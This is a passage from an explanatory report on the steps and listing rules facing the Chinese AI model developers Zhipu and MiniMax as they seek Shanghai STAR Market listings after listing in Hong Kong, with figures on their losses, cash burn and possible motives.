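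The Sunday announcement named the STAR Market, but MiniMax's board had approved only a preliminary proposal to explore issuing yuan shares, according to Lin in *MiniMax explores Star Market listing after Hong Kong debut*. MiniMax had hired advisers to assess whether it met the listing conditions, and said that any concrete plan would need further approval from the board, regulators and, where the rules required it, shareholders. It also warned that the proposal might change or not go ahead, as 雷达财经 reported in *四年亏近27亿美元，2000亿AI巨头回A却被“泼冷水”？* (2026).

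Listed companies often use such wording to protect themselves, but MiniMax had in fact decided much less than Zhipu. The day after MiniMax's announcement, Zhipu's board approved a range for the number of shares and a limit on the money it would raise. More than two weeks later, MiniMax had still not given an amount, according to 上海证券报's *科创板第五套标准扩围至大模型企业，智谱、MiniMax“回A”有望提速*.

CITIC Securities carried out a full investigation of MiniMax, held classes, and met regularly with the other advisers between 10 July and 13 October, according to its second progress report. It also pressed MiniMax to set clear business goals and work out how it would spend the new money. An application must include a spending plan, and MiniMax seems to have still been drawing one up more than four months after signing.

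CITIC Securities also reported that MiniMax had set up the internal bodies and written the policies that a listed company needs, but could improve how it put them into practice. Tutoring reports often contain remarks like this, and an outsider can't tell from this one whether the gaps were serious. For the next period, CITIC Securities planned to work with the law firm Commerce & Finance and the accountants Ernst & Young on governance and on preparing for acceptance.

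According to the article on 东方财富网, the mention of acceptance meant that MiniMax had entered the second half of its tutoring. That is a reasonable guess, though CITIC Securities gave no date. By 13 October MiniMax had spent 137 days in tutoring, longer than Zhipu's second round. But MiniMax had no earlier round to build on, and its advisers have additional legal questions to settle because its holding company is in the Cayman Islands.

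### Approval by the board and shareholders

Before a company can apply, its directors must propose how many shares to sell, where to list them and how to use the money, and its shareholders must then approve the plan. This can happen during the tutoring. Zhipu's board unanimously approved its plan on 1 June, two weeks before the CSRC website showed tutoring acceptance, and its shareholders voted on 22 June, five days after the acceptance appeared.

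Zhipu proposed to issue between 9,098,838 and 38,768,964 A shares, according to Webull's *Knowledge Atlas Technology Atlas announces annual general meeting* (2026). RTHK's *Zhipu joins Shanghai listing race as AI appetite booms* (2026), a Reuters story, gives this as 2% to 8% of the company's total share capital. The percentages refer to the total after the issue, according to GMT8 Press (2026). Zhipu had 445,843,090 shares at the time, so issuing the maximum would bring the total to 484,612,054, and the new shares would make up 8% of it.

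Zhipu issued about 42 million more H shares between June and the end of November. If the approved number of A shares stays the same, the maximum issue would now be 7.4% of the enlarged company.

The Reuters story said that Zhipu had not disclosed how much it wanted to raise, but the notice of the shareholder meeting gave an upper limit of 15 billion yuan. Most of that would go into developing Zhipu's main models, according to 财经网's *智谱科创板IPO辅导状态变更为“辅导验收”，拟募资150亿元* (2026).

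Shareholders can stop a plan at this stage. Zhipu needed a special resolution, which under Chinese company law requires two-thirds of the votes cast at the meeting. The founders and their partnerships held just under 30% of the shares, so they could not have passed the resolution alone unless very few other shareholders voted. The shareholders approved the resolution. MiniMax has no known concrete plan for its shareholders to vote on.

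### The reports of a withdrawal

In early July several media outlets reported that Zhipu had withdrawn its tutoring filing, which would have meant starting tutoring again before it could apply. Zhipu denied the reports on 7 July in Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Clarification Announcement* (2026), calling them inaccurate and suggesting that someone was spreading them to move the share price. It said that shareholders had approved the issue two weeks earlier and that the CSRC website showed the tutoring as complete. *智谱：媒体称撤回A股辅导备案报道失实* (证券时报) and *智谱回应“A股上市辅导撤回”传闻* (可, 2026) both reported the denial the same day.

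Zhipu also said that the reports "do not reflect the actual sequence of events", which suggests how the story may have started. Zhipu had withdrawn a filing in February and registered a replacement at the same time. Someone who came across that withdrawal in July could have mistaken it for a new one. This is a guess, since Zhipu did not say so itself.

The strongest part of the denial is its reference to the CSRC website, which anyone could check and Zhipu does not control. The denial did not say when Zhipu would apply. Three days later, 证券时报's *越疆科技、智谱、MiniMax……港股科创企业掀起“回A”热潮* (2026) reported only that Zhipu would choose a suitable time. In mid-October, 每日经济新闻's *港股公司加快“回A”步伐 硬科技资产青睐“H+A”模式* (2026) still listed Zhipu and MiniMax among the Hong Kong companies working toward a mainland listing, but mentioned no application from either.

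### Application and written questions

The sponsoring securities firm submits the application to the exchange with a draft prospectus, audited accounts, legal opinions and the sponsor's recommendation. The exchange has five working days to decide whether the documents are complete. If they are, it accepts the application and publishes the draft prospectus. Acceptance means only that the review can begin.

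Exchange staff then send written questions, normally within 20 working days. The company answers together with its sponsor, lawyers and accountants, and the exchange publishes the questions and answers. The process often takes two or more rounds. Reviewers can ask about almost anything that relates to the listing conditions or to what investors need to know, such as why one customer accounts for so much revenue, whether the company owns its technology, or when it expects to stop losing money.

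Dobot, a robot maker already listed in Hong Kong, reached this stage in its application to ChiNext, the Shenzhen exchange's board for growth companies. On 7 July it published its replies to a second round of questions. It forecast that in 2028 its revenue would be 1.723 billion yuan and its operations would break even, according to the 证券时报 article on Hong Kong companies returning to the mainland. Zhipu and MiniMax both lose a lot of money, so they should expect similar questions, and their answers could give Hong Kong investors new information too.

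An application can stall here without anyone rejecting it. The audited accounts in a prospectus are valid for six months after the date they cover, which can be extended by three months, and the exchange suspends the review if they expire. It can also suspend the review if the authorities are investigating one of the advisers, and it can end the review if the company takes too long to reply. Companies that expect a refusal often withdraw first, so formal rejections are few.

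Since 2025 the STAR Market has let selected technology companies submit a draft application for private "preliminary review" before they formally apply. The documents, including the exchange's questions and the company's answers, become public only once the exchange has accepted the formal application. This makes the lack of news about Zhipu harder to interpret. The company may be waiting for better market conditions, or the exchange may already be reviewing a draft. There is no public evidence of a preliminary review of either company.

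### The listing committee and the CSRC

When the staff have finished their questions, the application goes to the exchange's listing committee, which includes accountants, lawyers and other specialists. The committee questions representatives of the company and its sponsor at a meeting, then decides whether the company meets the conditions for issuing and listing shares. It can approve the application, reject it or postpone the decision. The company still cannot sell shares after a favourable vote, although news reports often describe the vote as approval of the listing.

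After a favourable decision, the exchange sends its opinion and the application documents to the CSRC for registration. The CSRC has 20 working days to decide. It relies largely on the exchange's work, but it can ask for more information, send the case back or refuse registration. Time the company spends answering questions does not count toward the 20 days.

Registration lasts one year, which is why Zhipu plans to issue its A shares within 12 months of receiving the registration document. A company can use that time to wait out a weak market. If it doesn't sell the shares within the year, it has to apply again.

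### Pricing and the first day of trading

Next, the company and its securities firms ask professional institutions, such as fund managers and insurers, how many shares they would buy and at what price, and use the bids to set a single offer price. Individual investors apply for shares at that price, and a ballot decides who gets them. The sale cannot go ahead if too few institutions bid, or if the offer price would give the company a market value below the minimum in its chosen listing standard.

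The share price will also determine how many shares Zhipu has to sell. The following estimates assume that investors in Shanghai pay the same price as those in Hong Kong and that a Hong Kong dollar is worth 0.86 yuan. At the 29 May closing price, Zhipu could have raised its 15 billion yuan by selling about 11 million shares. At the HK$524.50 that 东方财富网 reported on 16 October, it would have needed to sell about 33 million. Below roughly HK$450, even selling the maximum of 38.8 million shares would raise less than 15 billion yuan.

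A shares often trade above H shares, so Zhipu might do better than this in Shanghai. When it planned the issue, it could expect to reach its target by selling a number of shares near the bottom of the range. By October it would have had to sell about three times as many to raise the same money, and the extra dilution for existing shareholders is one reason it might wait.

Once the buyers have paid and the depository has registered the shares, the exchange admits them to trading. STAR Market shares have no daily price limit for their first five trading days and a 20% limit after that.

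### How long the remaining steps could take

The listing committee approved the application of Moore Threads, a designer of graphics chips, on 26 September 2025, 88 days after the exchange accepted it, according to Niu in *Sci-Tech Innovation Accelerates Again*. The company's shares began trading on 5 December, 158 days after acceptance.

Zhang reported in *Racing to Become the First Humanoid Robot Stock on the A-Share Market!* that the exchange accepted an application from the humanoid robot maker Unitree on 20 March 2026. The committee approved it 73 days later, on 1 June, and the application went to the CSRC the next day. The registration had taken effect by 6 July, according to a headline in 可's newspaper.

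| | Moore Threads | Unitree |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange accepts application | 30 June 2025 | 20 March 2026 |
| Committee approves | 26 September 2025 | 1 June 2026 |
| Days between the two | 88 | 73 |

The exchange had already done some of its work on Unitree in a preliminary review before the 73 days began, so that figure isn't directly comparable with Moore Threads' 88 days. The public dates don't show how much work was done beforehand. Moore Threads' review was still quick enough for Niu to present it as a success for the STAR Market's recent reforms. Zhipu and MiniMax could hope for similar treatment, since the government also wants to support AI developers, but Unitree and Moore Threads are closer to the fast end of the range than to the average.

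Unlike Moore Threads and Unitree, the nickel company Lygend Resources listed in Hong Kong first. It completed its mainland listing on 30 September 2026, according to 每日经济新闻, so a company can complete the process in this order. Lygend's business is very different from Zhipu's, but both are mainland companies with H shares. Lygend is a less useful guide for MiniMax, because MiniMax's holding company is offshore.

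Zhipu had not issued any A shares by the end of November 2026, when its monthly return, *股份发行人证券变动的月报表2026年11月*, listed only H shares and unlisted shares. If the exchange had accepted an application from Zhipu on 30 June 2026 and handled it as quickly as Moore Threads', Zhipu's A shares would have started trading on 5 December.

At the same pace, an application accepted in early December would lead to trading from about mid-May 2027. If the Beijing office issued Zhipu's completion letter in the second half of June 2026, the letter will probably expire a year later, and Zhipu would have to apply before then to avoid more tutoring. MiniMax still has to pass tutoring acceptance, settle the size and purpose of its share issue and obtain the required approvals, so even at Moore Threads' speed it is unlikely to trade in Shanghai before the middle of 2027.

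## The listing rules each company has to meet

A company can list on the STAR Market without ever having made a profit. The Shanghai exchange opened the board in 2019 with five alternative listing standards, and an ordinary mainland applicant needs to meet only one. Each standard sets a minimum expected market value, which is the Shanghai offer price multiplied by the company's total number of shares after the issue. The financial tests mostly get easier as the minimum value rises, so a company that investors value highly can qualify with weak financial results.

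Every applicant must also work in a field the board is meant to serve. The exchange's 2024 eligibility rules include artificial intelligence, so Zhipu and MiniMax should both meet this requirement.

### The five standards

| Standard | Minimum market value | Other tests | Zhipu | MiniMax, on the same tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 billion yuan | Profit in both of the last two years, totalling 50 million yuan; or profit last year and revenue of 100 million yuan | Fails | Fails |
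| Second | 1.5 billion yuan | Revenue of 200 million yuan last year; research spending of at least 15% of revenue over three years | Meets | Meets |
| Third | 2 billion yuan | Revenue of 300 million yuan last year; operating cash flow of 100 million yuan over three years | Fails | Fails |
| Fourth | 3 billion yuan | Revenue of 300 million yuan last year | Meets | Meets |
| Fifth | 4 billion yuan | No revenue test; the exchange judges technology, interim results, state approvals and market size | Meets the value test | Meets the value test |

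These thresholds appear in the Shanghai Stock Exchange's 2024 draft listing rules and match those in its October 2019 summary, *Equity Market*. The exchange revised the rules again in April 2025, but its explanatory note describes changes to company governance, such as giving audit committees the work of supervisory boards.

Zhipu had revenue of 724 million yuan and a net loss of 4.72 billion yuan in 2025, according to 财经网. Because of that loss, it cannot meet the first standard. Neither company can meet the third, because both companies' operations have used far more cash than they have brought in.

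MiniMax's 2025 revenue was about US$79 million, or 535 million to 570 million yuan depending on the exchange rate. It still had a net loss of US$358 million in the first half of 2026, according to Yicai Global's *MiniMax’s Shares Rise After Chinese AI Firm Narrows Loss, Grows Revenue* (2026).

Both companies meet the research spending test. Zhipu's revenue for 2023 to 2025 came to about 1.16 billion yuan, and 15% of that is 174 million. According to its Hong Kong prospectus, it spent about 2.2 billion yuan on research in 2024 alone. MiniMax spent about US$189 million on research that year, more than its revenue for 2023 to 2025 combined.

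Market value is no obstacle for Zhipu either, despite the fall in its share price. It would miss the fourth standard's 3 billion yuan minimum only if it sold its A shares for about 6 yuan each or less, while its Hong Kong shares traded at around 450 yuan in mid-October.

Both companies are also small enough, by share capital or number of shares, that publicly issued shares must make up at least 25% of the total. Zhipu plans to sell less than a third of that minimum in Shanghai, so it needs the exchange to count shares sold in Hong Kong. The drug developer BeiGene set a good precedent when it listed in Shanghai in 2021. Its new shares were only 8.6% of the total, below the 10% minimum for a company of its size, so the exchange must have counted shares sold elsewhere. It is less clear how the exchange would treat the 178 million older Zhipu shares that became H shares without a public sale.

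### How the fifth standard reached AI developers

All 20 companies that listed under the fifth standard in its first six years, up to mid-2025, developed new drugs, according to 21世纪经济报道's *科创板第五套标准拟扩容AI大模型 "梁文锋们"要来了* (2026). A new drug can take a decade to earn anything, but outsiders can check its progress through clinical trials. The standard requires a drug company to have permission for a phase II trial of at least one core product.

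The CSRC announced in March 2025 that it would resume use of the standard. That June it extended the standard to AI, commercial spaceflight and the "low-altitude economy" of drones and air taxis. The extension gave AI developers a route to listing in principle, but did not set an equivalent of the phase II trial for them.

On 17 June 2026, CSRC chairman Wu Qing announced the extension to large-model developers at the Lujiazui Forum, an annual finance conference in Shanghai (DIGITIMES, *China opens STAR Market pathway for AI model firms amid funding race*, 2026). The exchange issued its Guidelines No. 10 the same day. It also changed its rules that day to support companies in quantum technology, nuclear fusion, robotics and several other fields (Shen, *Shanghai clarifies IPO path for cash-hungry AI labs racing against US*, 2026).

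### What Guidelines No. 10 require

The guidelines have 15 short articles. They apply to companies whose main business is developing large models, providing them as a service or building applications on them. Both general-purpose models and models for a single industry qualify. The central requirements concern technology, interim results, approvals and the market.

**Technical advantage.** A company must show that it leads its field or heads a national AI project. The evidence can include its models' size, abilities and safety, advances in agents or in handling images and sound, and rankings in major Chinese and foreign evaluations over the past year. Zhipu could cite GLM-5.2, which it released the day the guidelines came out. 上海证券报 reported that GLM-5.2 ranked first among available models on Code Arena, where users compare models' web-development work without knowing which model produced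 it. MiniMax could cite M3, for which it designed its own attention mechanism, the part of a model that relates each piece of text to the others.

However, a company that leads the rankings when it applies may have fallen behind by the time reviewers ask about its position, which is presumably why the guidelines also cover its ability to keep improving its models.

**Interim results.** When it applies to list, the company must have released at least one large model that customers use at scale. This condition serves the same purpose for AI developers as the phase II trial does for drug companies. The Shanghai Stock Exchange called release and large-scale use "strong validation" that the business model works.

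The guidelines don't define "at scale", but they list evidence a company can offer: the number of users or devices, recent use of the model, download rankings on AI sites, and use in real businesses. Guidelines No. 9, the equivalent for rocket makers, are much more definite, requiring a company to have put a payload into orbit with a medium or large rocket that uses reusable technology. That is easy to verify, whereas exchange staff will have to decide how many users are enough for an AI company. MiniMax, with its hundreds of millions of users, should pass on any sensible reading. Zhipu also has a strong case, given how much its customers paid for its cloud service in early 2026.

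**State approvals.** A company must obtain the approvals required by law and complete the related assessments and filings. In China, a developer generally has to pass a security assessment and register its model before offering a chatbot to the public. Zhipu and MiniMax were in the first group to open chatbots under these rules, in August 2023. They would still have to show that their newer products comply.

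Companies with foreign business must also follow the rules on exporting technology and moving data across borders. These rules matter more for MiniMax than for Zhipu, because MiniMax makes most of its sales outside China. Reviewers could reasonably ask where MiniMax keeps foreign users' conversations and which of its companies owns the models.

Each company must have a competitive advantage in a clearly defined market with large existing or potential demand, and a definite plan for making money. Losses are acceptable, but the guidelines exclude a company whose commercial prospects are poor enough to threaten its survival.

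The company must also hold a prominent position in its industry. The exchange's drafting note describes investment by experienced professional institutions as an important consideration in judging this. Their backing is useful evidence because they have studied the company and risked their own money, but relying on it favours companies that have already raised money from well-known funds.

The sponsor and other advisers must check all of this and give a clear opinion on it.

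### Who needs the new route

Zhipu does not appear to need it. Its 2025 revenue was more than twice the fourth standard's minimum, and a company using that standard does not have to prove that customers use its models at scale. Its 2024 revenue, about 312 million yuan, was also just over the minimum, so Zhipu could have met the fourth standard's figures before the guidelines existed.

Other loss-making technology companies have already taken this kind of route. Xinhua's *科创板科创成长层首批新注册企业上市* (2025) distinguished Moore Threads from an applicant using the fifth standard.

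Guidelines No. 10 are for good developers that have not yet reached "a certain scale of revenue", in Shen's translation. They give no figure, so Zhipu could probably still apply under them. It might want to if it thought reviewers would welcome an early success for a new policy. 上海证券报 expected Zhipu and MiniMax to be the first to benefit. The timing encouraged that view, since Zhipu's status changed to tutoring acceptance on the day the guidelines came out.

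The route matters more to developers with many users and little revenue. A company that gives its models away can cite download rankings as evidence of use, even if it has few paying customers. 上海证券报 named several possible applicants: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and StepFun, which develop general-purpose models; Baichuan, which focuses on medicine; and ModelBest, whose models run on phones and other devices. Some of them may also have enough revenue for the fourth standard by the time they apply.

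Neither Zhipu nor MiniMax has disclosed which standard it will use. A draft prospectus would have to name one. Until each company publishes its draft, reports that it will list "under the fifth standard" are guesses, and the reports about MiniMax also leave out a separate set of rules for offshore companies.

### The growth tier

A loss-making company that lists on the STAR Market enters the market's growth tier, whichever listing standard it used. The CSRC announced the tier on 18 June 2025 as the "1" in its "1+6" reform package. The tier is for technology companies that have made a significant breakthrough and spend heavily on research but do not yet make a profit. The first three newly approved companies, two from biomedicine and one from semiconductors, joined on 28 October 2025, according to Xinhua.

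For investors, the tier mainly serves as a warning. Its shares carry a special label. Individuals must sign a risk statement before buying newly listed shares in the tier, but they don't need more money or experience than for other STAR Market shares. To leave the tier, a newly listed company must meet the profit and revenue tests of the first standard, so a single small profit may not be enough.

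The draft listing rules give investors some further protection while a company is losing money. The company's sponsor must state prominently in follow-up reports whether the company faces major risks. For three full financial years, controlling shareholders cannot sell shares they held before the Shanghai offering. In each of the next two years, they can sell no more than 2% of the company's total shares. These sales limits end once the company reports an annual profit, but a general 36-month ban on sales by controlling shareholders still applies.

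These limits would prevent Zhipu's founders from selling their stake quickly after a Shanghai listing. If Zhipu listed in mid-2027 and kept losing money, they could not begin selling until 2031, and could then sell only about 10 million shares a year between them. The founders and their partnerships held roughly 130 million shares in June 2026.

### MiniMax's market-value tests

Under mainland rules, an offshore company with a mainland business is a "red-chip" company. Deloitte's *Listing Rules* (2021) describes the five standards as the test for mainland companies without unequal voting rights. MiniMax faces different tests because it is offshore and because it has unequal voting rights.

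The market value an offshore company needs depends on whether it is already listed outside mainland China, including in Hong Kong. A company without such a listing needs an expected market value of 10 billion yuan, or 5 billion yuan if it has annual revenue of 500 million yuan. A company that already has one, like MiniMax, needs 200 billion yuan, according to the exchange's 2019 summary.

At the close on 29 May, MiniMax was worth about 226 billion yuan, enough to pass even that test, but it would have failed by October. Its shares touched HK$168.30 on 20 October, as 财新网's *MiniMax沉寂4个多月后再发新文本模型 大幅降价抢性价比市场* (2026) reported. Even if MiniMax had issued no shares since its Hong Kong offering, that price would have valued it at about 45 billion yuan.

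The 2019 summary is out of date on this point. In April 2020 the CSRC added a second option for offshore companies already listed elsewhere. It requires a market value of 20 billion yuan, internationally leading technology that the company developed itself, and a strong position in its industry. MiniMax was worth more than twice that amount at its October low. It would have to argue that its technology is good enough, much as a company using Guidelines No. 10 would, but it may not need the guidelines.

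The exchange's test for companies with unequal voting rights is easier. It requires an expected market value of at least 10 billion yuan, or at least 5 billion yuan with revenue of at least 500 million. MiniMax was well above the market value requirement in October, and its 2025 revenue was slightly above 500 million yuan.

Zhipu avoids all of these tests because it is a mainland company whose ordinary shares each carry one vote.

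### Ordinary shares or depositary receipts

An offshore company can sell either ordinary shares or depositary receipts in Shanghai. If it chooses receipts, it issues shares to a depositary, usually a bank, which holds them and issues receipts that trade in yuan. Investors own the receipts and normally vote through the depositary. With ordinary shares, investors own part of the company more directly. MiniMax's announcement in May referred to yuan shares, which suggests it would sell ordinary shares, though its plan was preliminary.

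The precedents favour ordinary shares. SMIC, a chipmaker incorporated in the Cayman Islands, already traded in Hong Kong when it sold ordinary shares on the STAR Market in July 2020. BeiGene, then also a Cayman company and losing money, did the same in December 2021. The chipmaker Hua Hong followed in August 2023, at a value well below 200 billion yuan. These companies resemble MiniMax in most respects, but none had a founder with ten votes a share.

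Ninebot, a scooter maker incorporated in the Cayman Islands, had unequal voting rights. It listed on the STAR Market in October 2020 using depositary receipts but, unlike MiniMax, had no earlier listing elsewhere. Xiaomi, which also had an offshore holding company and unequal voting rights, planned to sell depositary receipts on the mainland in 2018. The regulator sent it 84 questions, including why it considered itself an internet company, according to EqualOcean's *Looking through Essence of the SSE Star Market Regulations*. Xiaomi listed in Hong Kong and put off the mainland sale. This happened before the STAR Market opened, so it is a poor guide to how the exchange would treat MiniMax today.

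The CSRC's disclosure rule *公开发行证券的公司信息披露编报规则第24号* (2019) also gives offshore companies a choice of accounting standards. They can use Chinese standards or others that the finance ministry recognizes as equivalent. They can also keep international or American standards if they show how the figures would differ under Chinese ones. A company that chooses Chinese standards for its first application cannot switch after listing.

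### Yan's ten-vote shares

MiniMax's voting structure fits most of the exchange's limits. The draft rules allow at most ten votes a share, which is what MiniMax's Class B shares carry. Holders of shares with extra votes must be directors who have contributed greatly to the company, or entities those directors control, and together they must own at least 10% of its voting shares. Yan alone owned about 23% in August. Ordinary shares must carry at least 10% of all votes, and MiniMax's carried about 22% when it listed in Hong Kong.

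Unlike Hong Kong, Shanghai also removes the extra votes on mergers and on splitting up the company, which could reduce Yan's power. At the time of the Hong Kong listing, Yan had enough votes to decide a merger alone, but would have needed other shareholders' support with one vote per share.

This rule might not apply in full, because mainland rules let offshore companies follow the company law of the place where they are incorporated, provided that investors get broadly the same protection as on the mainland. MiniMax has not said whether it would change its articles or ask for different treatment. It is also unclear how the limits on selling would apply to Yan's existing shares, which Yan could otherwise convert and sell in Hong Kong.

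After a Shanghai listing, MiniMax could not issue more ten-vote shares anywhere, except in proportion to existing holdings through a rights or bonus issue. If a buyback gave the ten-vote shares a larger portion of the votes, the company would have to convert some of them into ordinary shares.

Zhipu's founders rely on their voting agreement instead. The exchange requires such an agreement to explain how joint control works and how it can end, so reviewers may ask what happens if the members disagree. The founders could not create shares with extra votes to protect themselves from later dilution, because the rules forbid a company from introducing such shares after it has listed.

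## Why both companies sought mainland investors

Zhipu and MiniMax said little in public about why they wanted to list in Shanghai. Zhipu said it wanted to widen its sources of finance and advance the development and sale of its models, according to 财经网. Liu (2026) reported in *MiniMax Plunges as Chinese ‘AI Tiger’ Readies Secondary Listing in Shanghai* that MiniMax hoped to maximize its valuation, financing flexibility and brand reach, though it is unclear whether MiniMax put it that way itself.

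Bankers, analysts and reporters have suggested other reasons, including higher share prices on the mainland, access to long-term state investors, a chance for early backers to sell their shares, and government policy. Neither company has confirmed these, but the companies' financial accounts, share counts and the order of events make some more plausible than others.

### Losses and the cost of computing

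| | Zhipu, 2025 | Zhipu, first half of 2026 | MiniMax, 2025 | MiniMax, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 724 million yuan | 954 million yuan | US$79.0 million | US$116.6 million |
| Gross profit | 297 million yuan | 252 million yuan | US$20.1 million | US$20.8 million |
| Net loss | 4,718 million yuan | 2,072 million yuan | US$1,872 million | US$358 million |
| Adjusted net loss | 3,182 million yuan | 1,964 million yuan | US$251 million | US$293 million |

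Zhipu's figures come from Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* and Z.AI's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). MiniMax's figures come from its annual report and its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026).

The net loss is a poor guide to how much money either company needs. Before listing, both companies had issued shares to private investors, and the terms of those shares made them count as debt. When a company's estimated value rose, so did this debt, and the increase counted as a loss even though no money had been spent. Such increases made up about US$1.59 billion of MiniMax's 2025 loss, according to TMTPost's *从港股千元股到备战科创板，MiniMax暗藏资本“阳谋”*. The adjusted net loss excludes these changes, share awards to staff and listing costs.

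Even on the adjusted measure, Zhipu lost more than four times its revenue in 2025, and MiniMax lost more than three times its revenue. Both ratios improved in the first half of 2026, but the losses kept growing. MiniMax's adjusted loss for those six months was larger than for all of 2025.

Most of the money goes to research, and most research spending goes to computing. Zhipu spent 3.18 billion yuan on research in 2025 and another 2.13 billion in the first half of 2026. Computing services accounted for 1.15 billion of the 1.6 billion yuan it spent on research in the first half of 2025, according to Caixin. Zhipu's workforce of about 980 cost 482 million yuan in the first half of 2026, less than a quarter of its research spending. MiniMax spent US$297 million on research in the first half of 2026, 2.4 times as much as a year earlier, mainly because it rented more computing power to train models.

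Sales were also growing quickly. Zhipu's ARR reached about 1.7 billion yuan in March, 60 times that of a year earlier. MiniMax's passed US$150 million in February and doubled by late May. Companies have some freedom in how they calculate ARR, but the half-year results support these figures. Zhipu's cloud revenue averaged 138 million yuan a month, close to the 142 million implied by its March ARR. MiniMax averaged US$19 million a month, between the US$12.5 million implied in February and the US$25 million implied in May.

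Despite this growth, gross profit (revenue minus the cost of serving customers) covered only 12% of Zhipu's research spending and 7% of MiniMax's in the first half of 2026.

Both companies' gross margins were also falling. MiniMax's fell from about 34% in the second half of 2025 to 17.9% in the first half of 2026. Zhipu's fell from about 38% to 26% over the same period as customers moved to its cloud service, which has lower margins than installing models on customers' own machines. MiniMax reported its 17.9% as a rise from 12.1% a year earlier; the 34% comes from subtracting its first-half figures for 2025 from its full-year ones.

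Neither company was trying to break even soon. On 28 May, the day before MiniMax signed its tutoring agreement, China Daily asked Yan when the company might make a profit. Yan replied that the industry's main concern was still how to speed up development.

### How long the cash would last

Zhipu had 2.26 billion yuan in cash at the end of 2025. Without the Hong Kong offering, that cash would have lasted eight and a half months at that year's adjusted loss. MiniMax had US$1.05 billion, enough for more than four years.

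The adjusted loss can understate how quickly a company uses cash, because it leaves out equipment purchases and payments for services not yet received. The change in the cash balance gives a better estimate. Zhipu started 2026 with 2.26 billion yuan, received about 4.36 billion from its Hong Kong offering after costs, and added 1.54 billion in bank loans, for a total of about 8.15 billion. It had 3.99 billion left on 30 June, so it used about 4.2 billion in six months, more than twice its adjusted loss.

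A large part of the difference comes from Zhipu's prepayments, mostly for computing, which rose from 116 million to 1.24 billion yuan. Zhipu had complained of a shortage of computing power since February, and suppliers can ask for money up front when customers are competing for capacity. It also spent roughly 350 million yuan to buy two companies, an expense that may not recur.

The same calculation for MiniMax gives a little over US$500 million, compared with an adjusted loss of US$293 million. Like Zhipu, MiniMax paid more in advance, and it also bought equipment.

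| | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Cash at end of 2025 | 2.26 billion yuan | US$1.05 billion |
| Would last, at the 2025 adjusted loss | 8.5 months | 50 months |
| Cash at 30 June 2026 | 3.99 billion yuan | US$1.32 billion |
| Would last, at the first-half adjusted loss | 12 months | 27 months |
| Would last, at the first-half use of cash | 6 months | 15 months |

MiniMax's cash figures include some investments, while Zhipu's don't. Including Zhipu's short-term investments and deposits would add less than two months to any of its estimates.

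Zhipu had 5.2 billion yuan of unused bank credit at the start of the year, so it was not about to fail, but it was spending quickly enough to need another large fundraising within about a year. A Shanghai listing can easily take that long to arrange, so its need for cash was a good reason to begin early. MiniMax was under less pressure, and TMTPost also judged that it was not short of money in the near term.

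### What Zhipu planned to buy

Zhipu planned to put 12 billion of the 15 billion yuan into its general-purpose models, 2 billion into its model-as-a-service platform and 1 billion into working capital. The 12 billion would pay for nearly three years of research at its early 2026 rate of spending.

Bamboo Works' *Listed less than half a year, Knowledge Atlas seeks A-share return* noted that Zhipu's fundraising target for Shanghai was more than three times what it had raised in January. Bamboo Works described the whole industry as in a "frenzied dash for cash". Caixin's *Zhipu Seeks $2.2 Billion Shanghai Listing to Fuel AI Expansion* (2026) also attributed the plan to the cost of computing and model development.

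Zhipu's need for money does not by itself explain why it sought to raise it in Shanghai. In July, Zhipu raised about 27 billion yuan from a single sale of new Hong Kong shares, nearly twice its Shanghai target, and MiniMax raised about HK$16 billion. In October, both companies were still preparing to list in Shanghai. They may have wanted as much money as possible, but Shanghai probably offered something that Hong Kong did not.

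### The A-share premium

Both companies may have sought mainland investors partly to get a higher share price. Caixin's *MiniMax Eyes Shanghai Listing as China AI Firms Chase Capital* (2026) described them as racing to secure higher valuations at home.

The Hang Seng Stock Connect China AH Premium Index compares the prices of large companies' A shares and H shares, with 100 meaning that they are equal on average. The index was around 120 in late 2025, so A shares traded at a premium of about 20%, down from more than 40% at the end of 2024. A common explanation for the premium is that currency controls leave mainland savers with few other places to invest, whereas investors in Hong Kong can choose from companies worldwide.

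At Zhipu's closing price on 29 May, Shanghai investors paying a 20% premium would have paid the equivalent of HK$1,914 a share, more than 16 times the January offer price. It is hard to say whether they would have paid that much, because the index is an average dominated by banks, insurers and other large, mostly profitable companies, and premiums vary widely between companies. In late 2025, SMIC's shares cost well over 50% more in Shanghai than in Hong Kong, while CATL's were cheaper on the mainland.

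배 (2026), in *[中 하드테크 IPO 빅뱅] ⑧'즈푸AI', 20배 급등 투자스토리 이어갈까*, argued that Hong Kong investors saw Zhipu as a rare chance to own a Chinese developer of large models, while mainland investors pay more for companies that reduce China's dependence on foreign technology. Zhipu fits that description fairly well, since it has a Tsinghua background and was running its models on more than 100,000 Chinese-made chips by mid-2026.

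Bae's main example was the chip designer Cambricon, which lost money for years and on 30 June became the first STAR Market company worth 1 trillion yuan. But Cambricon had begun making a profit in 2025, which weakens the comparison with MiniMax and Zhipu. Bae calculated that in July, even after a steep fall in its value, Zhipu was worth about 790 times its 2025 sales.

Earlier Shanghai offerings have had mixed results. Moore Threads' shares rose more than fivefold on their first day in December 2025. BeiGene is a closer comparison because, like Zhipu, it was losing money and already traded in Hong Kong. Its new shares closed 16% below their offer price on their first day in Shanghai.

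Moore Threads' debut also shows that a company may gain little from a high share price in Shanghai. Moore Threads had already sold its shares at the offer price, so the investors who bought them made the profit. Zhipu would benefit from a premium only if institutions offered it in their bids for the new shares.

Even then the benefit would be modest. At the mid-October price in Hong Kong, Zhipu would have to sell about 33 million shares to raise its 15 billion yuan. A 20% premium would reduce that to about 28 million. The shares it avoided selling would be worth around 3 billion yuan at the higher price, or 1.1% of the company.

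The owners of Zhipu's unlisted shares have much more to gain, because all 224.5 million of those shares would become A shares. At the mid-October price the shares were worth about 101 billion yuan, so a 20% premium would add 20 billion yuan on paper. These owners could instead ask Zhipu to convert their shares for trading in Hong Kong, as it had already done with 178 million others. A higher mainland price would be a good reason to prefer Shanghai, though the founders would have to wait years to sell.

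MiniMax has no unlisted yuan shares, so this motive doesn't apply to it. Its backers, around 30 institutions, own shares in the company that trades in Hong Kong and can sell them there once their lock-ups end. TMTPost suggested that these backers wanted a way to sell, but this is one of the weaker explanations for MiniMax's plan.

A better argument in the same article is that a Shanghai listing would give MiniMax a second market price. MiniMax's shares fell by more than a third between mid-March and late May. If investors in one city lost interest in AI, the company could try to raise money in the other. The protection would be limited, because bad news about MiniMax would probably lower both prices.

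### Mainland funds and individual investors

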